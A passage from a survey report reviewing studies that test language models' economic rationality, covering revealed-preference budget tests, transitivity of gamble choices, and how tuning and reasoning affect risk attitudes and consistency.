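The bias tests in the previous section compare answers to two versions of a question. Economists also test whether one stable ranking could have produced all of a subject's choices. This measures coherence, so it doesn't require right answers. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers gave chat models two such tests. In budget tests, a model divides a fixed sum between two goods as prices change. In transitivity tests, it picks one gamble from each of several pairs, and researchers look for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Chat models did well on both, but only one of the studies compared them with base models.

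### How two purchases can contradict each other

Suppose apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and a shopper spends $10 on two apples and four pears. Later, apples cost $2 and pears cost $1, and the shopper spends $10 on four apples and two pears. At the first prices, the second basket would have cost only $8, so the shopper could have bought it and had $2 left for more fruit. At the second prices, the first basket would also have cost $8. If more fruit is always better, no utility function can explain both purchases, because each basket would have to be strictly better than the other.

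The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions. A buyer who picks one basket when another is affordable reveals that the chosen basket is at least as good. These comparisons can form chains: if basket 1 is at least as good as basket 2, and basket 2 as basket 3, then basket 1 is at least as good as basket 3. GARP requires that whenever a chain ranks basket x₁ at least as high as basket x₂,

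p₂ · x₁ ≥ p₂ · x₂.

Here p₂ are the prices at which the buyer chose x₂, and p₂ · x₁ is what basket x₁ would have cost at those prices. GARP therefore requires that the buyer never pick a basket when one that ranks at least as high is strictly cheaper. In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all of them. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) points out that this makes the test complete, meaning that if a model's purchases pass, no further test of the same purchases can show that they fail to maximize a utility function.

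The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious the contradictions are. It counts a rejected basket as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the buyer spent, and the score is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, each rejected basket cost 80% of the budget. With e at 0.9, both baskets are still affordable with money to spare, so the contradiction remains. With e at 0.8, neither leaves any money over, so the contradiction disappears and the CCEI is 0.8. A score of 1 means there are no contradictions, except perhaps some that depend on a rejected basket costing exactly the whole budget. Andrews shows that drawing the prices at random makes such ties practically impossible.

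### GPT-3.5 divides its budgets more consistently than people

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave budget tests to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. In each round, the model divided 100 points between two goods, and after 25 rounds with different prices the researchers computed the CCEI. They ran the test 100 times in each of four domains, for a total of 10,000 decisions. In the risk domain, the goods were payoffs from two assets, only one of which would pay out. The other domains paired money today with money in a month, money for the model with money for a stranger, and meat with tomatoes. The team also recruited 347 people from a representative US sample.

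The prompts normally gave prices in the form "1 point = X units". In one variation, the team wrote them as "Y points = 1 unit" instead, which leaves the budgets unchanged. In another, they had the model choose from a list of 11 options rather than divide the points freely.

| | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: runs without a contradiction, out of 100 | 95 | 89 | 81 | 92 |
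| GPT-3.5: average CCEI | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| People: average CCEI | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5 with prices turned round | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5 with 11 options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

In the usual format, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in every domain. The two variations lowered people's scores too, but lowered GPT-3.5's more. Within the new wording, the model's choices contradicted each other far more often than before. This is more than a failure of invariance, because a model that had only switched to different preferences when the wording changed would still have made choices that agreed with one another.

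Chen and colleagues suggest that in an unfamiliar format GPT-3.5 falls back on common phrases from its training text, such as a 50-50 split. But a model that split its points evenly in every round would have a CCEI of 1, because an even split always maximizes the product of the two quantities. The explanation works only if the model split its points evenly in some rounds but not in others.

### What a CCEI near 1 shows

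A budget test is informative only if incoherent choosers usually fail it, and two budgets are too few for that. In the fruit example, shoppers contradict themselves only if they buy fewer than 3⅓ apples when apples are cheap and more than 3⅓ when apples are expensive. Each range covers a third of the possible ways to spend $10, so shoppers who picked at random would contradict themselves only one time in nine. With 25 budgets there are 300 pairs to compare, and Chen and colleagues found that 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP, so random choice clearly does not explain GPT-3.5's results.

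However, a model that follows a simple rule can pass this test as easily as one with considered preferences. A model that always puts every point into the first good never violates GARP, even when the goods are two equally likely payoffs and the second is cheaper. Chen and colleagues checked for this by measuring how strongly GPT-3.5 shifted its purchases towards whichever good became cheaper. On a scale where −1 means a perfectly regular response to prices, it averaged between −0.95 and −0.99, compared with −0.67 to −0.83 for people. These scores rule out always buying the first good, but splitting the points evenly, another simple rule, would have scored exactly −1.

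The utility functions that Chen and colleagues fitted to the choices also point to a simple rule. In each domain, they estimated the weight α on one good and the exponent ρ in a function that ranks bundles by

α × A^ρ + (1 − α) × B^ρ.

For GPT-3.5, α was between 0.50 and 0.51 and ρ was between 0.47 and 0.52 in all four domains. The estimates for people varied much more, with α from 0.51 to 0.74 and ρ from 0.33 to 0.98. If α and ρ are both exactly 0.5, the best choice is to divide the points in proportion to the exchange rates. For example, if a point buys two units of A or one unit of B, the chooser spends two-thirds of its points on A. A model could do this using only the numbers in the prompt, without considering whether the goods are tomatoes or money for a stranger. GPT-3.5 may have scored high in all four domains by following this one rule rather than by having separate preferences in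 each, but the estimates don't prove it.

Using only two goods also makes the test easier. With two goods, any cycle of three or more purchases includes two that directly contradict each other, so the test can't detect a chooser whose only inconsistency is a longer cycle. Andrews argues that tests with more goods and more budgets would be harder to pass, and notes that running them on models is inexpensive. In the risk domain, GARP requires only a stable ranking of bundles, which is a weaker condition than expected utility. The economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a stricter test for expected utility in 2015, but Andrews found no study that had applied it to language models by August 2026.

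Chen and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5-Turbo, which OpenAI had already tuned. They had no base model for comparison, so their results can't show whether the model's consistency came from text prediction or from tuning, or whether tuning had reduced it. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) later used GARP for training too, fine-tuning a forecasting model on purchases that satisfy it.

### Later models and assigned roles

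Two years later, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), a team that included two of the original researchers, gave similar tests to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their paper, *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reports average CCEIs of at least 0.994 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in both the risk and sharing domains. Llama averaged 0.953 for risk and 0.968 for sharing, while Qwen averaged 0.980 and 0.994.

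The small models' consistency depended on the format. When the team put all 25 rounds into a single prompt instead of presenting them one at a time, Llama's scores fell to 0.841 and 0.756, and Qwen's fell to 0.739 and 0.889. Both models also became less consistent when they had to pick from 21 listed options. Neither change lowered the scores of GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 by more than 0.005. These two larger, newer models didn't have the weakness that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-3.5, but small models still had it in 2025. The models differ in size, training text and tuning, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these made the difference.

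Wang and colleagues also assigned the models 14 roles that varied in gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. None of the 112 comparisons showed a significant change in CCEI. In other games, such as dividing money with another player, about 36% of the comparisons showed a significant change in the model's choices. Roles could thus change what a model preferred without making its budget choices less consistent. Chen and colleagues had likewise found that demographic roles made no difference to GPT-3.5's consistency.

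Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reported the opposite for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Its average CCEI was 0.127 in the role of a biotechnology expert and 0.298 in the role of an economist. Andrews cites this as evidence that roles reduce consistency, but the evidence is weak. Wen counted 99 GARP violations in 100 runs of the agent with no specialist role, compared with 100 for the economist and 88 for the biotechnology expert. Wen also misreports GPT-3.5's average CCEI in the earlier study as 0.873, when it was above 0.99 in every domain. A score as low as 0.127 is suspicious in itself. With two goods, it means that the model made two choices in which the bundle it bought each time would have cost only about an eighth of its budget the other time. Misread prices could easily produce such a result.

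On a harder test, most models did poorly. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asked 39 models five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to hide the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, a model chose from 100 sets of answers to all five questions. A different constraint linked the answers in each round, much as a budget links the quantities of two goods. A model passed if it was more consistent than 95% of simulated choosers who picked at random from the same lists. Seror didn't require a perfect score because a coherent model's preferred answers might not be on the list.

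Seven models passed, though only about two would have passed by luck. The other 32 were not reliably more consistent than random choice. Ability doesn't seem to explain which models passed, since the seven included Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Long lists of options made GPT-3.5 less consistent in the earlier budget test, so the format may explain some of the failures.

### Preferences that run in a circle

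Transitivity tests check directly for longer circles of preference. Amos Tversky designed five gambles for this purpose in 1969. Gamble A offers a 7/24 chance of $5.00, and each later gamble offers a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize, ending with gamble E, which offers an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The chances in neighbouring gambles look nearly equal, so a chooser may go for the bigger prize and prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. The difference in chances between A and E is large enough to notice, so the same chooser may prefer E to A, which completes the circle.

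A trader can exploit this with a money pump, without running any lottery between trades. The chooser holds E and pays a cent to swap it for D, then a cent each for C, B and A. It prefers E to A, so it pays another cent to get E back. It now has the gamble it started with and is five cents poorer. After 37 rounds it has paid $1.85, more than E's expected value of $1.83.

Because a model's answers can vary, researchers need a definition of transitivity for probabilities. Let P(A,B) be the probability that a model chooses A over B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that

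if P(A,B) ≥ ½ and P(B,C) ≥ ½, then P(A,C) ≥ ½.

A model satisfies this condition when its majority choices fit a single ranking. A stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity, requires P(A,C) in such cases to be at least as large as each of the other two probabilities.

The mixture model makes a different assumption, that the chooser draws a complete ranking at random each time and follows it. For up to five options, this is possible exactly when every three of them satisfy

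P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1.

Suppose a chooser takes A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. Under the mixture model, at least 80% of its rankings must put A above B and B above C, so it must take A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, it violates the mixture model but still satisfies weak stochastic transitivity.

Conversely, a chooser can fit the mixture model even though its majority choices form a cycle. For example, a chooser that draws the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often takes A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each.

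### Ten Llama models, with and without tuning

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested five base models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, and the chat or "Instruct" version that Meta had made from each. They used five sets of five gambles, three from Tversky and two from later research on people. They gave each model every pair of gambles within a set, in both orders and in six formats that presented the chances and prizes differently. With 10 random seeds, this came to 60,000 trials.

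Song and colleagues calculated two Bayes factors for each language model, gamble set and format, one for each definition of transitivity. Each Bayes factor measures how much better the answers fit a transitive model than an unrestricted one, which allows any probabilities. The team counted a violation when the answers favoured the unrestricted model by more than about three to one.

They found 11 violations in 600 tests, all in the tuned models. Seven were in Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the other four tuned models had four violations in 240 tests. Ten of the 11 violated the mixture model, and only one violated weak stochastic transitivity. Six of the 11 occurred when the prompt gave chances as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prizes, although the gambles were otherwise the same in all six formats.

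Song and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have caused the violations by making the models' answers more variable. Meta's tuning included both instruction tuning and preference training, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It is also doubtful whether tuning made the models less transitive.

The main difficulty is that an indecisive language model cannot violate the mixture model. If every choice probability lies between one-third and two-thirds, the left side of the inequality is at most ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1. A language model that chooses at random therefore satisfies the inequality. So does one that ignores the gambles and always answers "Gamble 1", because Song and colleagues combined the two orders of each pair, which would give every gamble a probability of exactly one half. Base models can have such habits. DaVinci, the GPT-3 base model in the previous section, always chose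 the first option in the certainty test.

The Bayes factors are consistent with this explanation. With five gambles, the mixture model allows only about 5% of all possible sets of probabilities, and the set in which every probability is one half lies well inside that 5%. Answers chosen by coin toss would therefore strongly support the mixture model. They would be inconclusive about weak stochastic transitivity, because chance alone would determine which gamble in each pair was chosen slightly more often. Song and colleagues found that the mixture model was generally the better fit for all the base models. Models with real but weak preferences could produce the same result, so it doesn't prove that the base models ignored the gambles.

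A decisive model, by contrast, can violate the mixture model while ranking the gambles sensibly. If a tuned model chooses A over B 95% of the time, B over C 95% of the time and A over C 85% of the time, its majority choices all agree with the ranking ABC, but the left side of the inequality is 1.05. Ten of the 11 violations could be of this kind. Only the violation of weak stochastic transitivity, by Llama 3 8B Instruct, is evidence of circular majority preferences. Tuning may therefore have made the models more decisive, and so made violations easier to detect, without making their preferences less transitive.

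Passing also doesn't protect a model against a money pump. An agent that chooses by coin toss satisfies both definitions, but if a trader keeps offering it swaps for a cent each, it accepts about half of them and steadily loses money.

The answer format also limits the comparison. When the base models could write freely, some produced unusable text, such as "I choose Gamble 1. I choose Gamble 2. I choose neither." The team therefore restricted every model to a single token after the words "I choose Gamble". This kept the base models on task, but it also stopped the tuned models from comparing the gambles in writing before they answered. A tuned model that could do so might not commit the same violations.

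Immediate answers from newer tuned models are mostly transitive. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 chat models choose between investments with different average returns and risks, again answering with a single token. They averaged each model's choices over both orders of each pair. When a model preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50% for random choice. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a later version of the model with the most violations in Song and colleagues' study, was transitive in 99% of cases. They tested no base models, so their results can't show whether tuning helped.

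The same 12 models did much worse on invariance. When both options were the same investment, nine models put at least 95% of the probability on one label. Adding a third investment that was worse than both also changed the models' relative preference between the original two. The change was small for Llama 3.1 8B but large for Google's Gemma 4, whose average score corresponds to a roughly 15-fold change in the odds.

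## 2024 to 2025: preference training and caution with money

Song and colleagues compared base models with tuned ones, but they couldn't separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of preference training. Training for helpfulness and harmlessness could change a model's preferences, for example by making it more cautious, and could also change how consistently its choices follow those preferences. Two research teams reported changes of both kinds in 2024 and 2025. However, neither team isolated the effect of preference training, and the models that one of them calls RLHF models probably had no preference training.

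### Mistral models that invest less

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B on a small public dataset about good conduct. The dataset has 58 questions on harmlessness, 59 on helpfulness and 61 on honesty, each with a good and a bad answer. If a user asks how to make a bomb, for example, the good answer is a refusal. They tuned one model for each quality and a fourth for all three. On questions held back from training, the fourth model was right at least 95% of the time, compared with about half the time for the starting model.

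The team then asked each model 100 times how much of $10 it would invest in an asset with an even chance of doubling the investment or losing it all. They repeated the question with $100 and $500. These are the average amounts invested.

| Model | Out of $10 | Out of $100 | Out of $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | $6.98 | $53.63 | $265.25 |
| Harmless | $5.00 | $49.60 | $247.22 |
| Helpful | $4.98 | $51.00 | $252.00 |
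| Honest | $4.62 | $48.82 | $234.75 |
| All three | $1.82 | $30.57 | $138.38 |

For each tuned model, they fitted the regression

amount invested = a + b × tuned,

where "tuned" is 1 for the tuned model's answers and 0 for the starting model's. Here b is simply the difference between the two averages. With $10 to invest, it was about −$2 for the harmless and helpful models, −$2.36 for the honest model and −$5.16 for the model tuned for all three, and all four differences were statistically significant. With $100 or $500, only the model tuned for all three differed significantly from the starting model. The paper's claim that each quality on its own makes a model more cautious therefore rests on the $10 question. The significance tests also treat 100 answers from one model as independent evidence. They can't show how much a second model would differ after the same tuning, and Itzhak and colleagues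 found that a new random seed alone can reverse the sign of a bias.

The task is also a poor measure of caution, because the expected payoff is $10 whatever amount is invested. Someone who invests x dollars ends up with 10 + x or 10 − x dollars, with equal probability. A chooser who considers only expected value is indifferent between amounts, one who is even slightly cautious at every level of wealth should invest nothing, and one who likes risk should invest everything. An average investment of $4.62 rather than $6.98 therefore doesn't indicate a somewhat more cautious utility function.

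The harmless model invested exactly $5 every time, which reveals almost nothing about its preferences. When asked directly, it called itself risk-neutral all 180 times, and a risk-neutral chooser could invest any amount in this task. It may simply have named the midpoint. With $100, its average and spread match those of 99 answers of $50 and one of $10. The team changed the stakes but never the odds or the payoff, so the results can't show whether the model would have invested more or less than half if the investment had been better or worse.

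The harmless model responded to a direct instruction, though unevenly. When the prompt described it as risk-averse, it invested 37 cents of $10 and $1.18 of $100, but $223 of $500. In another task, the model tuned for all three divided money between a US stock fund and Treasury notes, and it responded to information about returns. It put 35% into stocks when the prompt gave average returns from non-recession periods, and 4% when it gave returns from recessions. The starting model's stock share fell less, from 54% to 43%.

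### The tuning was supervised

*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), a later version of the paper, states in a footnote that the team used supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of the RLHF process. In this report's terms, that is instruction tuning with ethical content. The models learned to imitate good answers, and no reward model scored the answers they generated. The later experiments started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which had already been instruction-tuned. The experiments therefore show what a second, very small round of supervised training can do and don't test RLHF.

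The later version also has a better investment task. The asset has a 67% chance of losing the investment and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times that amount, so each dollar invested gains an average of 0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67 = 15.5 cents. A chooser who maximizes expected value invests all $10. The cautious chooser with u(x) = √x invests about $1.29, and an even more cautious one with logarithmic utility invests 62 cents.

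The team added four other measures and asked each question 100 times.

| Measure | Starting model | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls itself risk-averse, times out of 100 | 35 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Willingness to take risks, 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 6.27 | 7.02 | 6.03 | 4.05 |
| Invested out of $10 | $5.65 | $3.62 | $4.71 | $3.77 | $1.05 |
| Choice among six gambles, 1 = safest | 4.50 | 4.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
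| Share in a stock fund, 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 5.40 | 6.92 | 6.26 | 3.49 |

Only the model tuned for all three was clearly more cautious on every measure. The helpful model described itself as risk-averse every time, but it also rated itself more willing to take risks and put more into stocks than the starting model did.

The honest model's choices are also inconsistent. Tuning made it always pick the second-safest of the six gambles, an even chance of 24 or 36. A chooser with logarithmic utility would prefer the gamble with an even chance of 20 or 44, because 20 × 44 is more than 24 × 36. Within the usual family of power and logarithmic utility functions, the honest model must therefore be more cautious than a logarithmic chooser, and should invest less than 62 cents of its $10. It invested $3.77 on average, and more than half of its money when it had $100 or $1,000. No single function from this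 family explains both its choice of gamble and its investments.

The model tuned for all three invested nothing when it had $100 or $1,000. Ordinary caution doesn't explain this. If the utility function u is smooth, the value of a very small bet depends almost entirely on its average gain, so even a very cautious chooser should invest something when that gain is positive. A chooser who weighs even the smallest losses at least 23% more heavily than equal gains would invest nothing, but it would also invest nothing with $10, and this model invested about $1.

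It also invested nothing out of $10, whether the prompt described it as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving. However, its stated willingness to take risks rose from 4.1 with the risk-averse prompt to 6.2 with the risk-loving one. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng interpret the unchanged investment as a sign of lasting risk aversion, but it could equally be a fixed answer to this kind of question.

To see whether the effect was general, they also tuned GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B on the same data, then regressed each model's change in risk-taking on its change in ethics score. In the investment task, a 10-point rise in ethics score was associated with investing 81 cents less out of $10. The regression uses 500 answers from each model, but each model has only one change in ethics score, so the slope depends on five data points. Mistral, which had the largest rise in ethics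 score and one of the largest falls in risk-taking, strongly influences the slope.

The comparison also lacks a control model tuned on a similar number of examples unrelated to ethics, so the changes could be due to any small round of tuning rather than to the ethical content. Tuning also lowered Mistral's score on a test of judging sentiment from 70% to 17%, so it affected more than the model's attitude to risk.

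The Mistral models also read company earnings calls and predicted changes in capital spending on a scale from −1 to 1. The average prediction fell from 0.124 for the starting model to 0.001 for the model tuned for all three, which the paper presents as excessive caution. But the scoring gave a zero to both "no change" and "no information is provided", so a model could also average near zero by usually answering that the call provided no information.

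### Fitting utility functions to six models

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tested consistency more directly. They created two sets of 10,000 choices between two gambles, one with equal expected values and one with different expected values. For each language model, they looked for a utility function that predicted its choices when used with the S-shaped curve described in the first section. They tried about ten families of functions, including u(x) = x, power functions, and the value function from prospect theory, in which losses count for more than equal gains. The table gives the share of new choices that the best function predicted.

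| Model | Group in the paper | Different expected values | Equal expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | base | 69.6% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | base | 74.9% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | instruction-tuned | 93.9% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | instruction-tuned | 82.7% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | RLHF, by elimination | 73.7% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | RLHF, by elimination | 60.1% | 55.6% |

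The paper concludes that instruction-tuned models behave consistently with some standard utility functions, while base and RLHF models deviate more from all of them. This is weak evidence because each group had only two models. When expected values were equal, the two general Qwen models tied, and the mathematics model did better than both. The Qwen results may also contain an error. When expected values differed, the paper gives the two general models the same accuracy, to a hundredth of a percentage point, for six of the seven functions it reports, which is very unlikely for two different models.

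That leaves the Llama pair as the main evidence. Six of the seven functions predicted only 55% to 56% of Llama Instruct's choices, little better than guessing. The seventh, Epstein-Zin utility, which economists designed for choices over time, predicted 93.9%. With the fitted values, it ranks one-off gambles in almost the same order as an extremely cautious power function, u(x) = −x^(−2.53). A chooser with this power function would value an even chance of $100 or $1,000 at only about $131. The ordinary power form probably fitted badly because, at such an exponent, the utilities of payoffs in the hundreds of dollars differ by about a millionth, too little for the fitting method to pick up. Llama Instruct's choices therefore look coherent, and far more cautious than its "average" score on a standard risk-tolerance questionnaire suggests.

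The group labels are a bigger problem, because the models that had preference training are the two labelled instruction-tuned. Wang, Li and Chen themselves describe Qwen2.5 7B Instruct as trained to align with human preferences, and Meta used preference training for its Instruct models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B learned by imitating a reasoning model's worked solutions, without RLHF. Qwen2.5 Math 7B is a base model with extra training on mathematical text, and its developer, Alibaba, released the tuned version separately. With the labels corrected, the two preference-trained models have the best fit when expected values differ. This is weak evidence that tuning as a whole makes choices more coherent, which is the opposite of what the paper's summary suggests about RLHF.

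A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks stable preferences, because random variation and a habit of picking the first option both lower accuracy even if u never changes. The team limited answers to 50 tokens and used examples to get the DeepSeek model to reply with a single letter, so its score of 60.1% measures how a reasoning model chooses with almost no room to reason.

Ordinary instruction tuning also made the models' questionnaire answers more responsive to instructions about risk. The two Instruct models' scores rose by 27 and 29 points when the prompt asked for boldness instead of caution, compared with 10 and 20 points for their base models. Scores of 18 or less count as low risk tolerance and scores of 33 or more as high. The Mistral model, by contrast, invested nothing whatever the prompt said. Wang, Li and Chen also fine-tuned models to follow a chosen risk attitude, an approach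 similar to later attempts to train consistency directly.

### Why a coherent reward can produce incoherent choices

Preference training may make models more coherent in practice, but its objective doesn't guarantee coherence, as the first section explained. The reward model, a Bradley-Terry model, gives scores r(x, y) that rank whole answers to one prompt, and nothing requires the rankings for different prompts to agree.

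Suppose a model can give only two answers, one taking the gamble and one taking the certain money. Under the exact solution to the RLHF objective,

log-odds of gambling = starting log-odds + [r(x, gamble) − r(x, certain)] ÷ β.

If the difference in reward always equals the difference in expected utility under one fixed utility function u, this is the S-shaped curve P(gamble) = σ(τ × ΔU + b), where τ = 1/β and b is the starting log-odds. The training would then produce a chooser with stable preferences and some noise. But fitting a reward model to raters' comparisons doesn't impose this condition.

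For example, one prompt might describe the options as "a guaranteed payment or a gamble", and another might describe them as "a small payout or a big opportunity". Raters might prefer a cautious reply to the first and a bold reply to the second. If the preferred reply scores one point more in each case, β is 0.5, and the starting model chooses each option half the time, then the trained model takes the guaranteed payment 88% of the time after the first prompt and 12% of the time after the second. The model fails the test of invariance because only the wording has changed, even though the rewards contain no contradiction. The same difference would be reasonable in advice to two people with different needs.

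Rewards can also favour an option that no rater prefers. If raters like careful explanations, and these appear more often with cautious recommendations, training will make the model more cautious even if the raters don't care about risk. Raters' own biases are a further problem, for which researchers have since proposed a remedy.

Majority preferences that form a cycle are a separate problem, since no reward model can represent them. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can represent any majority preferences that contain no cycle. They also prove that if at least three raters rank the answers with some randomness, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows.

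A cycle can arise across prompts even when raters' preferences contain none within any single prompt. If three separate prompts each offer one pair of gambles, the highest-scoring answers can be to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. A model that learned these answers perfectly would get the highest score on every prompt and could still be exploited by a money pump.

This argument concerns what preference training allows. Neither the Mistral experiments nor the fitted utility functions test it, because neither team trained or examined a reward model. A direct test would compare one model before and after preference training on the same gambles, with different wordings and pairings. This is feasible because the Allen Institute has published versions of Tulu 3 from each stage of its training.

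## 2025 to early 2026: reasoning models choose gambles by expected value

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models and found that reasoning models chose between gambles almost exactly by expected value, while conversational models did not. As part of this comparison, they ran a version of the test proposed at the end of the previous section, which gives one model the same gambles before and after a stage of its training. They used Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and found that the difference was already present after supervised training on worked solutions, before any reinforcement learning.

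### Three pairs of gambles, asked in many ways

The study uses three pairs of options, similar to those that Kahneman and Tversky gave people.

| Pair | Option A | Expected value | Option B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 33.00 | 34% chance of 96 | 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,500 for certain | 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 0.70 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.80 |

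Someone who chooses by expected value takes A in the first two pairs and B in the third. In a second version the payoffs are losses, and the same person picks the opposite option each time to minimize the expected loss. The power utility x^ρ from the first section, with its mirror image for losses, leads to the same six choices for any ρ between about 0.73 and 1.24. A model can therefore agree perfectly with expected value and still be somewhat cautious or somewhat risk-seeking.

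Ge and colleagues listed the options in both orders. They asked for only "A" or "B", the letter with one sentence of explanation, or the letter with a brief mathematical explanation. In most prompts they also replaced the stated odds with histories, lists of 20 or 100 payoffs drawn at random from each option. This made 36 questions with stated odds and 288 with histories, and they asked each model every question 10 times. For comparison, 360 people in the United States answered six questions each.

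The true averages of the two options in the first pair differ by 0.36, but with 20 draws per option, chance typically moves the gap between the recorded averages by about 15. The worse option therefore often has the better record, and a model that sensibly followed the record would disagree with the true odds. The best models' scores with histories are too high for choices to have been marked against the true odds, so the team presumably compared them with the averages in the records.

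### Two clusters of models

For each question, the team recorded how often a model chose option A, and correlated these shares with the choices an expected-value maximizer would make. The three frontier reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1. The four frontier conversational models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were all below 0.5. People scored only 0.14, probably because the team had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from the theory.

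Models in the same group also resembled each other, with correlations above 0.8, while correlations between the groups were typically about 0.6 or less. Open models from Alibaba and the Allen Institute split the same way. Neither group chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42, but three pairs of gambles are weak evidence of human likeness in general. Researchers later studied that broader question with Psych-201.

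Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash can answer with or without thinking first, so the label "conversational" may describe whether thinking was turned on more than how the models were trained.

The split between reasoning and conversational models held up under small changes to the prompt. When Ge and colleagues tried three different opening phrases on eight of the models, reasoning models correlated with one another at 0.91 on average, and with conversational models at 0.31. The team also resampled the answers 1,000 times and found the same clusters (p < 0.001). Chance variation in the answers is therefore unlikely to explain the clusters, but they could still depend on the choice of gambles, because every resample uses the same three pairs.

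A correlation doesn't measure how strong a preference is. A model that chose the better option 60% of the time in every question would have a correlation of 1. A model that always chose the first option would have a correlation of 0, because the team presented the options in both orders. The order strongly affected conversational models' choices but barely affected reasoning models'. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from the position habits that Itzhak and colleagues found in GPT-3, rather than from how the models weigh money against odds.

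Reasoning models also scored higher on what the paper calls frame consistency, which gives a model full marks if it reverses its choice when gains become losses. This requirement goes beyond invariance, because losing money is a different outcome from winning it. A cautious person might prefer a certain gain of 3,500 to an 80% chance of winning 5,000. The same person should prefer a certain loss of 3,500 to an 80% chance of losing 5,000, since the certain loss is smaller than the gamble's average loss of 4,000 and carries no risk. These choices are coherent, but the pair scores zero on frame consistency.

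### Decisiveness separates the groups more than risk attitude

To describe the choices in more detail, Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to each model. In the first section's notation, a payoff x is worth x^ρ, and a loss of the same size is worth −x^ρ. A weight replaces each probability p:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

The weights equal the probabilities when γ = 1, and small probabilities get too much weight when γ is below 1. The chance of picking an option follows the S-shaped curve, with separate steepness values τ for gains and losses. An expected-value maximizer has ρ = γ = 1 and a very large τ; the team capped τ at 1,000. These are the results with stated odds.

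| Chooser | ρ | γ | τ for gains | τ for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 802 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 832 | 711 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.84 | 815 | 857 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 221 | 244 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.86 | 0.82 | 181 | 149 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.89 | 27 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 | 0.01 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 |

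The two DeepSeek models have nearly identical values of ρ and γ, but τ is more than four times as high for the reasoning model. Apart from GPT-4.1's γ, the reasoning and non-reasoning models in the table overlap in their attitudes to risk (ρ and γ) but not in steepness (τ).

A higher τ matters most when the options are close in value. Suppose a chooser values money at face value, scaled so that 100 counts as 1. The gap in the first pair is then 0.33 − 0.34 × 0.96 = 0.0036, and the chooser takes the better option 97% of the time with τ at 1,000 and 67% of the time with τ at 200. In the second pair, the gap on the same scale is 0.1, and the chooser takes the better option practically every time at either τ.

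However, the fitted τ reflects position bias as well as random choice. The formula has no term for position, so a model that reliably picks the first option appears to choose at random once the two orders are combined. When the team measured decisiveness directly, as the average share of the more popular answer to each question, all the models were fairly decisive, and the gap between the groups was smaller than for consistency across orders. The human figures pool 360 people, so a τ near zero for losses could reflect disagreement between people, even if each person would have answered the same way every time.

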